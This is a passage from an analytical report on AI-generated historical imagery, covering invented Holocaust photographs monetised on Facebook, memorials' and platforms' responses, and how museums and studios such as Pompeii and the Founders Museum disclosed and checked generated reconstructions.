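| Realistic picture, no notice | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Same picture, "AI-generated" label | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Same picture with a working uncertainty display | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |

In this example, the origin label makes visitors doubt the shutters, but it makes them doubt the road nearly as much, so the score hardly moves. An uncertainty display is worth adding only if it raises the score, because its purpose is to help visitors doubt the right parts of the picture. A museum that asked only "do you trust this picture less?" would wrongly conclude that the label had worked.

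By the same rule of thumb for sample size, a museum would need about 400 visitors per display to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two displays. Asking 30 visitors about a colour scheme is still worthwhile because it can reveal that none of them found the legend, but it can't show that one scheme works slightly better than another.

### What people say they want

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not, even though the labels had made participants who saw them slightly worse at judging claims. Wanting labels is still reasonable, since people may want to know where a picture came from for its own sake, or out of fairness to photographers, whether or not it helps them judge a caption.

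Participants' impressions of how well the labels worked were less reliable. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, and 48.9% said some human-made images had been wrongly labeled. The question itself may have prompted these answers. Still, a museum that labels everything correctly can expect some visitors to suspect mistakes, and may need to explain how it decided which pictures to label.

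Of the participants, 33.6% thought it worse to leave an AI image unlabeled, 17.4% thought it worse to label a human-made image as AI-generated, and 47.5% thought the two mistakes equally bad. An archivist might well consider the false label worse, because deniers could cite an "AI-generated" label on a real photograph of a massacre as evidence that it was faked.

Before the survey, the researchers held five online discussions with 18 people from Europe and the United States. The participants thought labels were useful but distrusted systems that depend on uploaders to disclose their use of AI, since dishonest uploaders won't. They wanted simple, consistently applied rules and a label on every AI image. They might expect different treatment for images that AI had only partly generated or edited, which would include most reconstructions made with care. The group was small and mostly comfortable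 with technology, so it can't represent the public, but researchers can use its answers to choose questions for a larger survey.

All of these opinions come from social media users. Museum visitors may feel differently, because they have often paid to enter and expect the curators to have checked the exhibits. That trust could make a label less damaging, or it could make a generated picture more disappointing. The written codes described earlier are the best record of opinion among archaeologists, film researchers and archivists, but people who join a committee or sign an open letter probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. Surveying a random sample of a professional body's members would be more representative, and could also show who had used a generator in the past year and whether they had labelled the result.

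## Generated images of the past on social media

The experiments described so far used pictures that researchers chose, whereas people on social media post whatever holds attention. Journalists, fact-checkers and museums have recorded some of these images. The best-documented case is invented photographs of the Holocaust, which began to appear in spring 2025, mainly on Facebook.

### Who posts the invented Holocaust scenes

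In May 2025, journalists at Newsru.co.il, a Russian-language news outlet in Israel, noticed Facebook posts that paired a portrait of an elegantly dressed child with a short life story of a Holocaust victim. The fact-checking outlet Provereno investigated and published its findings as *Holocaust for Sale* (2025). Many of the names came from the database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, but the posters invented the dates, places and circumstances of death. Several posts, each with a different portrait, described a Bluma Kestenberg who was born in Kraków in 1928 and died at Auschwitz in 1943. The database lists two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909, neither from Kraków. Some posters also took real photographs of victims from the Auschwitz museum's page and altered them with AI.

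Provereno found nearly a dozen pages of this kind and little to suggest a single organiser. Their administrators were in several countries, including India, Myanmar and Nigeria. One page, "90's History", had been the official page of the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office until March 2024. The BBC later traced many images to a group of creators in Pakistan who work closely together to make money from Facebook. Both findings could be true, because people who don't know each other can still copy whatever makes money.

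Meta pays invited Facebook page owners according to the views, likes, comments and shares their posts get. Provereno cites an estimate of about $0.0065 per engagement. At that rate, a "90's History" post about Holocaust victims that drew 9,600 likes, almost 1,270 comments and more than 970 shares would be worth about $77. The median post in a collection from the summer of 2026, described below, had 115 likes, 4 comments and 5.5 shares, worth roughly 80 cents. The pages that Provereno studied published 10 to 50 posts a day, so an owner with typical posts might make $8 to $40 a day and would lose almost nothing by deleting one.

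These sums are estimates. Provereno could not confirm that the pages were in the payment programme, and the BBC could not verify any creator's earnings. Fazal Rahman, a Pakistani who lives on such payments, told the BBC that a view from the West earned about eight times as much as one from Asia, which would explain why people in South Asia write these posts in English.

Rahman said he did not make Holocaust images and had not known what the word meant. The BBC saw an instructional video in which a creator asked a chatbot for key historical events to use as material, and the answers included the Holocaust. Martin Degeling, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics, told AFP that makers have to keep switching topics to get emotional responses, and that the Holocaust seemed to be the latest topic (AFP report carried by Malay Mail, 2025).

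Other makers have political aims. CyberWell, an organisation that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that it had confirmed as antisemitic. According to CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, 21.5% of them contained hate speech about the Holocaust, often mockery rather than outright denial. Makhortykh (2026) points out in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that the motive behind a post is often unclear because many posters are anonymous.

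### What the memorials found

German memorials at former Nazi camps have published examples of AI-generated images. The Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site reproduces one from a Facebook post called "The Blanket of Strangers", which it recorded in August 2025. The Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg shows an invented scene of a prisoner with soldiers behind him. Researchers at the Sandbostel memorial identified another image. Amateur Photographer (2026) reproduces it beside a supposed scene from Bergen-Belsen in which a dead prisoner has three legs.

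Mareike Kelzenberg, a historian at Sandbostel, told the magazine that generated images may be too sharp, repeat the same face, have the wrong perspective, or show the wrong uniforms or buildings, and that they usually come without a source. She added that generators have begun to produce deliberately grainy, blurred pictures. Most of these signs will become rarer as generators improve, but a missing source will still be a good reason for doubt.

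Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, dated August 2026 and available on the Neuengamme memorial's website, gives a more systematic count. It analyses 50 images and 50 videos of concentration camps that 60 Facebook accounts posted between 1 June and 7 August. ("AI slop" is a common name for low-quality generated material that people post in bulk.) The table shows how many carried a sign that AI had made them.

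| Sign of AI | Images | Videos | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label added by Meta | 52% | 16% | 34% |
| Watermark of an AI company | 2% | 26% | 14% |
| No sign at all, even in prominent comments | 34% | 48% | 41% |

A post can carry more than one sign. Readers themselves pointed out the use of AI under about one post in five.

There is no complete list of such posts from which to draw a random sample. Possin began by searching Facebook for "Neuengamme", added posts that Facebook recommended, and limited how many came from the most active accounts. His percentages therefore describe only this collection, as he acknowledges. The collection also contains only fakes that he recognised. A label makes a fake easier to recognise, so the labelled share of all such posts may well be lower than 34%.

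Nobody knows how many of these images there are. The historian Iris Groschek, who works at Neuengamme, told AFP that on some sites new examples appeared once a minute. Researchers could estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately, and if the first finds n₁ posts, the second finds n₂, and m posts are in both sets, the total is roughly:

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

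If the two teams found 200 and 150 posts, with 30 in common, the estimated total would be about 1,000. This estimate is too low if Facebook shows both teams the same popular posts, and it leaves out any fakes convincing enough to fool both teams.

There may be many posts, but few individual ones reach many people. The most popular post in Possin's collection had 2,307 likes, and he judged that none had gone viral. The BBC had found images with tens of thousands of likes and shares, but journalists usually hear about the posts that spread furthest.

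### The open letter and the replies

On 13 January 2026 the memorials published an open letter to the platforms, which a network of historians and educators called Digital History and Memory had drafted. Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives the text. The signatories include the main concentration camp memorials in Germany, the Arolsen Archives, which hold records on victims of Nazi persecution, and the Jewish Museum Berlin. They asked platforms to:

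- work with memorials, archives and experts to improve the detection of false Holocaust material
- act against AI content that distorts history without waiting for users to report it
- let users report such content as misinformation
- exclude accounts that spread it from all payment programmes
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing

Under the last demand alone, an invented camp scene could stay online if it were labeled. The demand about payment fits the evidence better, because the makers appear to work mainly for money and earn it through volume.

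Rinke and Mackenzie reported for Reuters that Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported clear labels, and removal "where necessary". That is looser than the memorials' demand to remove every unlabelled item. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) reports that he also said nobody should profit from the images, and reminded platforms of their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act.

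TikTok told the memorials that it wanted to exclude the accounts from payment and introduce automated verification. By late January, Groschek said, no American company had replied to the memorials. Meta did tell German television that it had deleted some of the reported accounts for inauthentic behaviour, and that AI content was technically difficult to spot. Similarly, in 2025 Meta removed several pages for spam and impersonation but told the BBC that the fake images did not break its content rules. A page that posts invented victims under its own name may therefore comply with Meta's rules.

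Platforms act more often against open hatred. CyberWell reports that, of the antisemitic posts it collected from each platform, TikTok removed 88.2%, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%. Many of those posts were violent, and platforms enforce their rules on violence more strictly. A sentimental picture of a child who never existed contains no violence or slurs. The media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), also thinks platforms have little interest in regulating any content, because politicians in the United States readily call such regulation interference with free expression.

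The posts were still appearing in August 2026, when *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* (Summers, 2026) examined some about survivors who had settled in Australia. One included a supposed childhood photograph of Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland. Kraus said the boy did not look like him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The post also gave the wrong birthplace and birth year, and falsely said he had been a prisoner at Auschwitz. Most of the accounts were run from Pakistan, and many of the pictures had no label.

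In October 2026 the German government gave €100,000, and Google's charitable arm €300,000, to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative, a non-profit organisation that grew out of two Munich universities. The initiative's system adds a time stamp, the institution's signature and an identifying cryptographic fingerprint to an archive's digital file (Hesse 2026, *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen*). The Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials have run pilots. The system can prove that an archive vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't identify or remove fakes, and archives still have to establish what the original photograph shows.

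### Whether the images trivialise the Holocaust

In the letter, the memorials claimed that generated images distort history by minimising and trivialising it. Reuters translated the German as "trivializing and kitschification", which are different faults. A picture can trivialise suffering by playing it down, or it can show suffering as terrible but be sentimental about it.

The evidence that these posts are sentimental is good. Possin sorted them by theme, and a post could have more than one. Of the posts, 33% showed prisoners helping one another and 28% showed grateful prisoners meeting their liberators. Only 18% focused on the perpetrators, and 11% showed prisoners who were dead or badly injured. He concluded that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down. The small number of posts showing dead prisoners may not reflect the makers' views, since platforms restrict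 violent images.

Some images also play down the suffering. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, told AFP about images of well-fed prisoners that suggested conditions were not so bad. CyberWell's examples of mockery also play down the suffering. Neither source shows what share of Holocaust images do this.

A set of scenes can misrepresent history even if every scene is plausible. Concentration camp prisoners did share bread, and Allied soldiers did free survivors, but a feed in which most prisoners are alive and about to be rescued gives a false account of camps where the Nazis murdered people on an enormous scale. Checking each picture for wrong uniforms would not reveal this problem.

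The evidence about how these images affect viewers is much weaker than the evidence about what they show. Wagner sees the results of trivialisation and denial in the attitudes of some young visitors, but he says these visitors come particularly from rural areas of eastern Germany where far-right thinking is dominant. They may have learned these attitudes from people around them. The experiments on doctored photographs make it plausible that generated images affect beliefs, but none of them tested images like these.

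### Whether they make people doubt real documents

The memorials also claimed that viewers increasingly question authentic documents. The best evidence comes from Pawel Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, who told the BBC that people had begun to comment under its posts that a photograph was AI-generated. This is a first-hand report from an institution that publishes genuine photographs every day, but it doesn't include the number of comments or how many there were before 2025.

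Most other versions of this claim are predictions. Toby Walsh, a Sydney AI researcher, argues in DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) that people who see many fakes stop believing real pictures too. LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes*, an article from the Munich university where the founders of the Global Authentic Memory Initiative studied, describes a risk that politically motivated people could in future dismiss genuine records as AI fabrications. Researchers call the advantage such people gain the "liar's dividend". Makhortykh, who studies Holocaust memory and AI, also describes the loss of trust in historical facts as a risk.

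There is still good reason to take the claim seriously. The tests described earlier found that people often mistake real photographs for generated ones. In comments on a fifth of the posts in Possin's collection, readers usefully pointed out the use of AI, but readers can be just as suspicious of genuine photographs. Holocaust deniers also have a motive to encourage such suspicion. Sawicki warned in 2025 that once fake victims exist, somebody may claim that the real ones were invented too.

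The Auschwitz Memorial could test the claim with its own records by calculating, for each month from early 2024, the share of comments under its genuine photographs that call them AI-generated. A rise after the spring of 2025 would fit the memorials' account. But doubt may be growing about photographs of every subject, so the memorial would need to compare its figures with those of an archive whose subject fakers have ignored, perhaps old locomotives.

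### Why the age of cameras is the riskiest

In July 2026 the German broadcaster DW examined three generated videos of historical scenes. DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026) begins with the historian Sebastian Kubon asking whether video existed at the time. A supposed film of ancient Pompeii cannot be real, because video did not exist then. It also shows people who move like zombies and a woman who looks far too modern.

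The second video imitates the famous 1945 photograph of American soldiers raising the flag on Iwo Jima. The camera glides towards the soldiers' faces as in a Hollywood film, one soldier in the background glitches, and the video has a watermark from Veo, Google's video generator. The third is a supposed security-camera recording of the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, with the caption "Momemnt of Explosion".

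| Scene | Could a camera have recorded it? | What a viewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Pompeii, first century | No | The date is enough |
| Iwo Jima, 1945 | Yes | The photograph in the US National Archives |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | No genuine footage of the explosion exists |

DW considers such videos most dangerous when authentic footage exists and the video could be real, because large numbers of fakes threaten to displace the genuine record. The Chernobyl example suggests that a gap in the record is at least as dangerous. Viewers who doubt the flag video can compare it with the photograph, but they have no image of the explosion to check. Only a spelling mistake gave the Chernobyl video away, and better software or proofreading would have prevented it.

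The Holocaust is a similar case. Cameras were common in the 1940s, so a photograph from inside a camp is possible, but few genuine ones survive from inside Auschwitz. Fakers fill the gap with the scenes people expect. In Possin's collection, 69% of posts showed barbed wire or fences, and 61% were in black and white. Roland Meyer, a media scholar in Zurich, calls the idea that AI can fill gaps in the archive "a deceptive promise". The historian Jürgen Zimmerer says that pretending to have footage of an event makes something seem clear when it isn't.

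### The reply from fiction and re-enactment

Novelists, painters and film-makers have always invented scenes, including scenes of the Holocaust, and a museum that shows a feature film about a camp can hardly object to invention itself. The memorials do not object to it, and they said in their letter that AI can be useful in historical education. Makhortykh sees promise in a project about the laundry at Auschwitz by students and staff of the Konrad Wolf Film University of Babelsberg, near Berlin.

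The reply justifies invention, but it does not justify presenting an invention as a record. A cinema audience knows that actors are playing the prisoners. The Facebook page that showed a supposed prisoner at Flossenbürg claimed to share "true, human stories", and many of these posts attach invented lives to the names of people who really died. DW also notes that a documentary's director or production team decides how to portray the past, whereas a generator produces whatever looks plausible.

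The comparison with fiction fits some of the videos better than it fits the images. Possin found that most of the videos had the polished look of a feature film, with smooth camera movements and strong lighting, so some viewers may take them for film clips. The images more often imitate news photographs. But 74% of all posts had captions that matched the picture, typically with about 100 words of supposed historical background, and a viewer who recognises the style of a film may still believe the caption. A notice such as "invented scene, no such photograph exists" would label the posts as fiction, though it might also reduce the income from them.

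### Videos of the dead, and who may consent

In autumn 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, an app for making and sharing realistic short videos. More than a million people downloaded it in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). Users soon made videos of dead public figures, including the actor Robin Williams. TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that some videos showed the civil rights leader using racist language. His daughter Bernice King complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Gutierrez, 2025).

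On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that the company had paused depictions of him at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but that public figures and their families should have the final say over their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same exclusion (CP24, 2025), so it was up to families to notice depictions and object to them.

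The arrangement did not last long, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app (AP, 2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September as the end of access for other developers' software. An exclusion one company granted to an estate did not bind the makers of other video generators.

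An estate's consent is separate from accuracy. King's estate could refuse permission for a generated depiction in which an actor's voice repeats one of his recorded speeches word for word, or approve an advertisement with an invented scene of King praising a telephone. Heirs may prefer a flattering portrait to a true one, so a historian who wants to show an unpopular decision has reason to worry that the family will refuse permission.

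Relatives can nevertheless be good judges of whether an image is accurate. Kraus knew about his glasses, and the grandson of Olga Horak, a survivor who died in 2024, could immediately tell that a portrait was not of his grandmother. Their evidence is useful whether or not they have a legal right over the image.

An opt-out system that relies on representatives does not protect people who have none. Many Holocaust victims died with their whole families, so nobody is left to file a request for them or to remember whether they wore glasses. Public databases list their names to commemorate them, and the makers of invented portraits can take names from these databases.

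## Museums, films and governments that used generated scenes

Unlike the many anonymous people who post invented Holocaust scenes, museums, film studios and governments put their names to the scenes they generate, so historians can ask them what evidence they used and who checked the result. Between 2024 and 2026, an archaeological park, the White House, a film director's AI studio and a small museum in Italy all presented generated scenes, and they disclosed very different amounts about them.

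### The man with the mortar at Pompeii

On 27 April 2026 the Pompeii Archaeological Park released a picture of a man fleeing the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 with a large bowl over his head. It was the park's first use of AI to reconstruct a victim. Paolo Kirschner, an archaeologist and computer specialist who works with the University of Padua's digital heritage laboratory, made the picture. According to the excavation report, *Il rinvenimento di due vittime dell’eruzione fuori porta Stabia a Pompei* (Amoretti, Bonetto and colleagues, 2026), he used ChatGPT Pro for the basic image, Adobe Photoshop to retouch it and insert the bowl, and Google's Nano Banana Pro for the surroundings and the "cinematic" details.

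The excavators found the man's skeleton near a tomb outside Porta Stabia, one of the city's southern gates. He lay curled on his right side, with his right arm raised to a fractured terracotta mortar, a bowl for grinding food. He had a lamp near his left hand and an iron ring on that hand's little finger. Ten bronze coins lay by his pelvis, probably in a purse that has rotted. His teeth suggest an age of about 35, though his pelvis suggests the late twenties.

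The excavators also estimated that he died between five and six in the morning on the second day of the eruption. Pumice, a light volcanic stone, fell on Pompeii for about 17 hours, until roughly six that morning. No more than 20 centimetres of it covered him, which would have taken at most 80 minutes to fall at an average of 15 centimetres an hour.

The table compares these finds with the published picture and a later video version, as described in Smithsonian magazine's *This Man Fled Pompeii as Mount Vesuvius Erupted*, Popular Science's *AI makes Pompeii victim’s final moments look shockingly real* and EarthSky's *Archaeologists recreate Pompeii victim using AI technology*.

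| Feature | What the excavators found | What the picture or video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar | Beside his head, with his right arm raised to it | He holds it over his head |
| Movement | A body curled up on its side | He is running |
| Face | A skull | A complete face with a terrified expression |
| Clothes | None, though soil samples may contain traces | A brown tunic |
| Ground | The upper part of a pumice layer outside the gate | A street strewn with debris |
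| Background | Signs that he needed a lamp to see his way | Vesuvius on fire in the distance |

Good evidence supports the mortar, and running is a fair inference for a man who died on a route to the sea. The ground he runs on is more doubtful. Pumice around Pompeii is up to 2.7 metres deep, so a man with 20 centimetres of it above him may have died on about 2.5 metres of loose stone, far above any street. The burning mountain is possible, because Pliny the Younger, who watched the eruption from across the bay, reported flames on Vesuvius. However, falling stone may have hidden them from anyone at the gate.

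The archaeologist Colleen Morgan offers one explanation of how such details get through. In SAPIENS's *The Hopes and Hazards for AI in Reconstructing Ancient Worlds*, she argues that drawing a site helps archaeologists form a more detailed mental model of it, and that they lose this benefit when AI does the drawing. An illustrator can't draw the man's feet without deciding what he is standing on. Morgan also recalls that reconstruction artists have hidden unknown areas behind clouds of smoke.

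The face caused the most confusion. *Archaeologists at Pompeii use artificial intelligence to reveal face of one victim*, an Associated Press report (Zampano, 2026), described techniques that translated "skeletal and archaeological data" into a human likeness. Readers could easily have taken this for facial approximation, which itself leaves skin, hair and much of the nose and ears undetermined. However, Amoretti and colleagues describe no skull measurements for this purpose and no tissue depths. Smithsonian magazine noted that the team had not explained exactly how the image reflected the finds, and contrasted the image with the work of forensic artists.

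The park was open about the picture's origin. In a statement carried in Finestre sull'Arte's *Pompeii, artificial intelligence reconstructs for the first time the escape*, it called the picture an experimental prototype. In the excavation report, Amoretti and colleagues caption it as an attempt at reconstruction using AI tools and concede that many of its details could be changed. They don't say which ones, and they don't publish their prompt, whereas Barceló and Tzerpou published theirs for the La Draga house. The best short caption came from EarthSky, an American science website: "the image is fake … but the man was real." However, it tells readers nothing about the tunic.

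Jacopo Bonetto, a professor of archaeology at Padua, and Gabriel Zuchtriegel, the park's director, reviewed the picture, supervised Kirschner and wrote the part of the report that defends the experiment. They argue that older methods took so much time and money that few sites could afford them, and that archaeologists who dismiss AI pictures as video-game art risk professional snobbery. Most visitors, unlike archaeologists, can't look at a row of columns and imagine the roof. Bonetto and Zuchtriegel add that less qualified people will make these pictures if archaeologists don't.

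Bonetto and Zuchtriegel also found the whole process difficult to control. They warn that experts may unconsciously come to accept what the software proposes, even where it conflicts with their own knowledge. Expert supervision is therefore vulnerable too, since someone who has looked at forty versions of a street may stop asking whether there should be a street there.

Marcello Mogetta, an archaeologist at the University of Missouri who had no part in the project, told Popular Science that the picture was a responsible use of AI because qualified archaeologists had based it on a published account of the finds and released it through official channels. He didn't comment on the ground or the clothes in the picture.

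By June the team had turned the picture into a video, which adds movement and so more conjecture. In July Il Bo Live, the University of Padua's magazine, interviewed Bonetto and Kirschner for *AI e archeologia pubblica*. Bonetto said that archaeologists had been wrong for decades to address the public in academic language and with the same precision as in their research. The article usefully distinguishes scientifically documented reconstruction from interpretive visualisation, but the picture itself did not carry that distinction.

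In October 2026, Zuchtriegel condemned an Instagram post about victims from Pompeii's House of the Golden Bracelet, published on a profile in a university professor's name. According to Archeologia Viva's *Attenzione* (2026), he called the use of AI to invent images and stories of the victims "repugnant" and objected that the activity was linked to a fundraising site. Martini's *Pompei* (2026), a report for the news agency Adnkronos, says his main objection was a lack of scientific foundation. Múlt-kor's *Hamis AI-képek terjednek a pompeji vulkánkitörés áldozatairól* (2026) reports that the park's code of ethics supports only scientific uses of AI.

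The park's picture doesn't fit that rule well, since Bonetto and Zuchtriegel say they made it to promote research and heritage. Archeologia Viva nevertheless presented it as an example of good practice, developed exclusively from scientific evidence. Six months earlier, the picture's supervisors had described it as open to improvement in many details. The park's advantage over the Instagram post is a published excavation report that anyone can check. But a person scrolling past both would see two realistic pictures of people dying at Pompeii. In the gallery where the park displays casts of the Golden Bracelet victims, the explanatory panels use drawings by the illustrator Simonetta Capecchi, which viewers wouldn't mistake for photographs.

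### Talking founders at the White House

The Founders Museum opened in 2025 in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the White House, ahead of the 250th anniversary of American independence. A White House task force made it with PragerU, a conservative non-profit that makes educational videos and is not an accredited university. The museum has 82 paintings, including portraits of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence, and more than 40 short AI-generated videos in which historical figures tell their stories (NPR, *‘Founders Museum’ from White House and PragerU blurs history, AI-generated fiction*, 2025). Visitors scan QR codes to watch the videos (the historian Tisby, *Why PragerU Doesn’t Belong in the White House*).

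The White House told NPR that the exhibit uses AI to bring people and events to life. Marissa Streit, PragerU's chief executive, said a White House team of experts and PragerU scholars made the videos together, using widely referenced historical sources. She described the sources in general terms, calling the videos "careful interpretations" grounded in letters, speeches and original writings of the period.

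Historians objected mainly to the words. In one video, John Adams says that facts do not care about feelings, a slogan associated with the commentator Ben Shapiro, who presents videos for PragerU. Gizmodo's *Trump’s New History Exhibit Features Fake Quotes From AI-Generated Founding Fathers* and 404 Media's *White House Partners With PragerU to Make AI-Slopified Founding Fathers* both highlighted the line. The scriptwriter could have used a similar line that Adams did say. In 1770, defending British soldiers who had fired on a crowd in Boston, he told the jury that "facts are stubborn things".

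Brendan Gillis of the American Historical Association told NPR that viewers can't always tell whether a figure really said the words or a scriptwriter supplied them, a point the association repeated on its website. Karin Wulf, a historian at Brown University, objected to the video of Mercy Otis Warren, in which Warren, a writer who sharply criticised the founders, offers bland remarks about liberty. Wulf's complaint is about what the video leaves out, so even complete footnotes to Warren's lines would not answer it. Gillis likewise thought the exhibit presents a narrow set of experiences as if they were all the history that people need.

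Reporters paid less attention to the faces, although some of these must also be conjecture. The Founders Museum has a portrait of every signer, but John Trumbull left several out of his painting of the Declaration because he could find no reliable likeness of them.

The founders' speech is easier to grade than most parts of a reconstruction because their letters and speeches are in print. PragerU could publish each script with quotations, paraphrases and invented lines in different colours, and cite a source for each quotation and paraphrase. If the scriptwriters worked from original writings, as Streit says, they would already know most of this information.

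Instead, the White House wrote to governors and ambassadors to encourage them to show the exhibit in state capitols, schools and embassies. PragerU also commissioned a touring version for children. 404 Media's *I Visited the Freedom Truck to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* reports that six trucks were to travel through the 48 contiguous states over the following year. They carry similar generated figures of George Washington, the flag-maker Betsy Ross and others. Children have less help than historians in working out which of the figures' words the real people said.

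### The American Revolution as a web series

*On This Day... 1776* is a series of short films about the American Revolution, made by film director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, Primordial Soup. TIME magazine's production arm, TIME Studios, released the first two episodes on YouTube on 29 January 2026 and planned more throughout the year. They cover George Washington raising a flag outside Boston on 1 January 1776 and the publication of Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*. Primordial Soup used Google DeepMind technology for the pictures. CFJC Today's *Darren Aronofsky’s AI Studio Creates Revolutionary War Series With Human Voice Actors* (2026) reports that members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA provided the voices.

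Primordial Soup disclosed its use of AI in the announcement and described the series as grounded in historical records. It also called the series "animated", which suggests drawings, but *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea*, published by Ars Technica in 2026, describes photorealistic scenes with avatars of Washington, Paine and Benjamin Franklin. Few adults will think that a camera filmed Washington, so viewers are unlikely to be mistaken for long about how the scenes were made. It remains unclear which parts of the scenes come from the records.

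The credits for Darren Aronofsky and TIME's AI-generated series name Aronofsky, the lead writer Lucas Sussman and the composer Jordan Dykstra, but not the people responsible for the generated visuals, according to 80 Level's *Darren Aronofsky & TIME's AI-Generated Series Fails to Inspire the People*. Viewers therefore can't tell from the credits whom to ask about a visual detail, such as why a coat is blue. The cue sheet that documentary producers recommend would at least record which prompts and reference pictures the studio used.

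PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) reports that some of the text on Paine's pamphlet is illegible. This is plainly an error, because copies of *Common Sense* survive in libraries and anyone can look up its title page. The studio could have corrected it by inserting a photograph of a real copy, as Kirschner inserted the mortar.

The flag is a better example of hidden conjecture. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* identifies it as the Continental Colors, which had thirteen stripes and a small British flag in the corner. In his letter, Washington calls it only "the Union Flag", and flag historians disagree about whether he meant the Continental Colors or the ordinary British flag. A novelist can simply write "the flag", but a film has to show one or the other.

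Most of the complaints were about quality. PetaPixel reported that viewers had swamped the videos with negative comments, many asking why TIME, long a source for historians, would publish "AI slop". The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution* mocked the waxen characters in the trailer. TIME Studios' president, Ben Bitonti, defended the series as "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI". These reactions mostly date from the first days after the release, so they don't show whether the studio later corrected the pamphlet or changed its methods.

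Because the series is a drama, it can reasonably invent dialogue and faces, and EU law allows lighter disclosure for evidently creative works. The justification for invention is weaker when the makers also advertise the series as grounded in records and publish it under the name of a news magazine. A short list of sources under each video would take little effort and would let viewers judge how grounded it is.

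### An avatar from a Roman bust

Generated prehistoric scenes are harder to examine. Morgan mentions that a museum (in an animation of the Mesolithic, the period before farming) and a television documentary about Stonehenge used AI, but she names neither. Il Bo Live mentions that the Padua laboratory has visualised a protohistoric lake at Montegrotto Terme. A Roman display in Liguria is better documented because its designers published the prompt.

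The antiquarium at Nervia, on the site of the Roman town of Albintimilium near the French border, owns one piece of sculpture. It is a marble bust of a man from a local family, the Apronii, carved around the time of the emperor Hadrian. Its designers made a talking avatar of him to welcome visitors and tell the town's history. LuBeC (2024), a heritage conference in Lucca, published their slides, which give the prompt:

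"a cinematic photo of a man in his sixties, good-natured expression, frontal"

The rest of it asks for short curly hair, a thick beard, "ultra realistic color" and a dark background.

The bust is good evidence for the curls and the beard, and it may support the age. The good nature is one person's reading of a marble face, and a sculptor working for a family may have carved the expression they preferred. The colours of his skin, eyes and hair would need support from traces of ancient paint on the marble, and the prompt mentions none. It doesn't mention Rome, the family or the town either. If the designers also gave the generator a photograph of the bust, that photograph supplied most of the likeness, and a different prompt could have produced the same features with a sterner expression.

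The display also adds a voice and words. No speech by this man survives, so unlike Adams he can't be misquoted, but the display makes him the town's guide, a role he never had. Museums often use historical characters as guides, and an actor in a toga could play this one. Visitors can see that an actor isn't an ancient Roman, but they may think a face animated from a real portrait shows the man as he was.

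The slides identify the evidence, and the prompt shows what the designers asked for, which is more than the other three projects published. But the designers addressed the slides to heritage professionals and do not name anyone who reviewed the likeness. A useful gallery caption would need only two sentences, one explaining that the features follow the bust in the next case and the other that AI supplied the colouring, movement and voice. Visitors could then compare the likeness with the bust.

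### How the projects compare

The table rates what the makers made public. "Unclear" means that neither the makers nor the reporters cited here settle the point.

| Project | Origin stated | Conjecture marked | Sources named | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pompeii, man with the mortar | Yes, with the software listed | Partly; picture called improvable, but no detail marked | Yes for the finds, no for the rest | Yes, by two archaeologists who ran the project |
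| Founders Museum | Yes, by the White House | No; real and invented words run together | Only in general terms | Unclear; unnamed experts helped to make the videos |
| *On This Day... 1776* | Yes, in the announcement | Unclear; no marking reported | Only "historical records" | Unclear; no historian in the reported credits |
| Nervia avatar | Unclear for visitors; prompt published for professionals | Unclear | Yes, the bust | Unclear |

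The three larger projects all disclosed that they had used AI, but none is known to have marked which details were guesses. Disclosing the use of AI is easier, because one sentence covers a whole film and the makers may even enjoy the publicity. To mark guesses, someone has to go through the picture and acknowledge how much of it has no evidence behind it. That makes the scene look less impressive, which is awkward for an institution that has just announced a breakthrough.

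The Pompeii picture is the only one whose reviewers are known, and both of them ran the project. They judged an attractive, nearly finished image and noticed that they were inclined to accept it.

Public criticism didn't make up for the missing reviews, because critics mostly noticed errors in their own fields. Historians caught the false quotation, and film and photography writers caught the gloss and the garbled print. In the coverage cited here, nobody questioned the depth of the pumice or Washington's flag, although the evidence on both is public. Catching an error that only a specialist in volcanic deposits would see requires having one check the picture before release.

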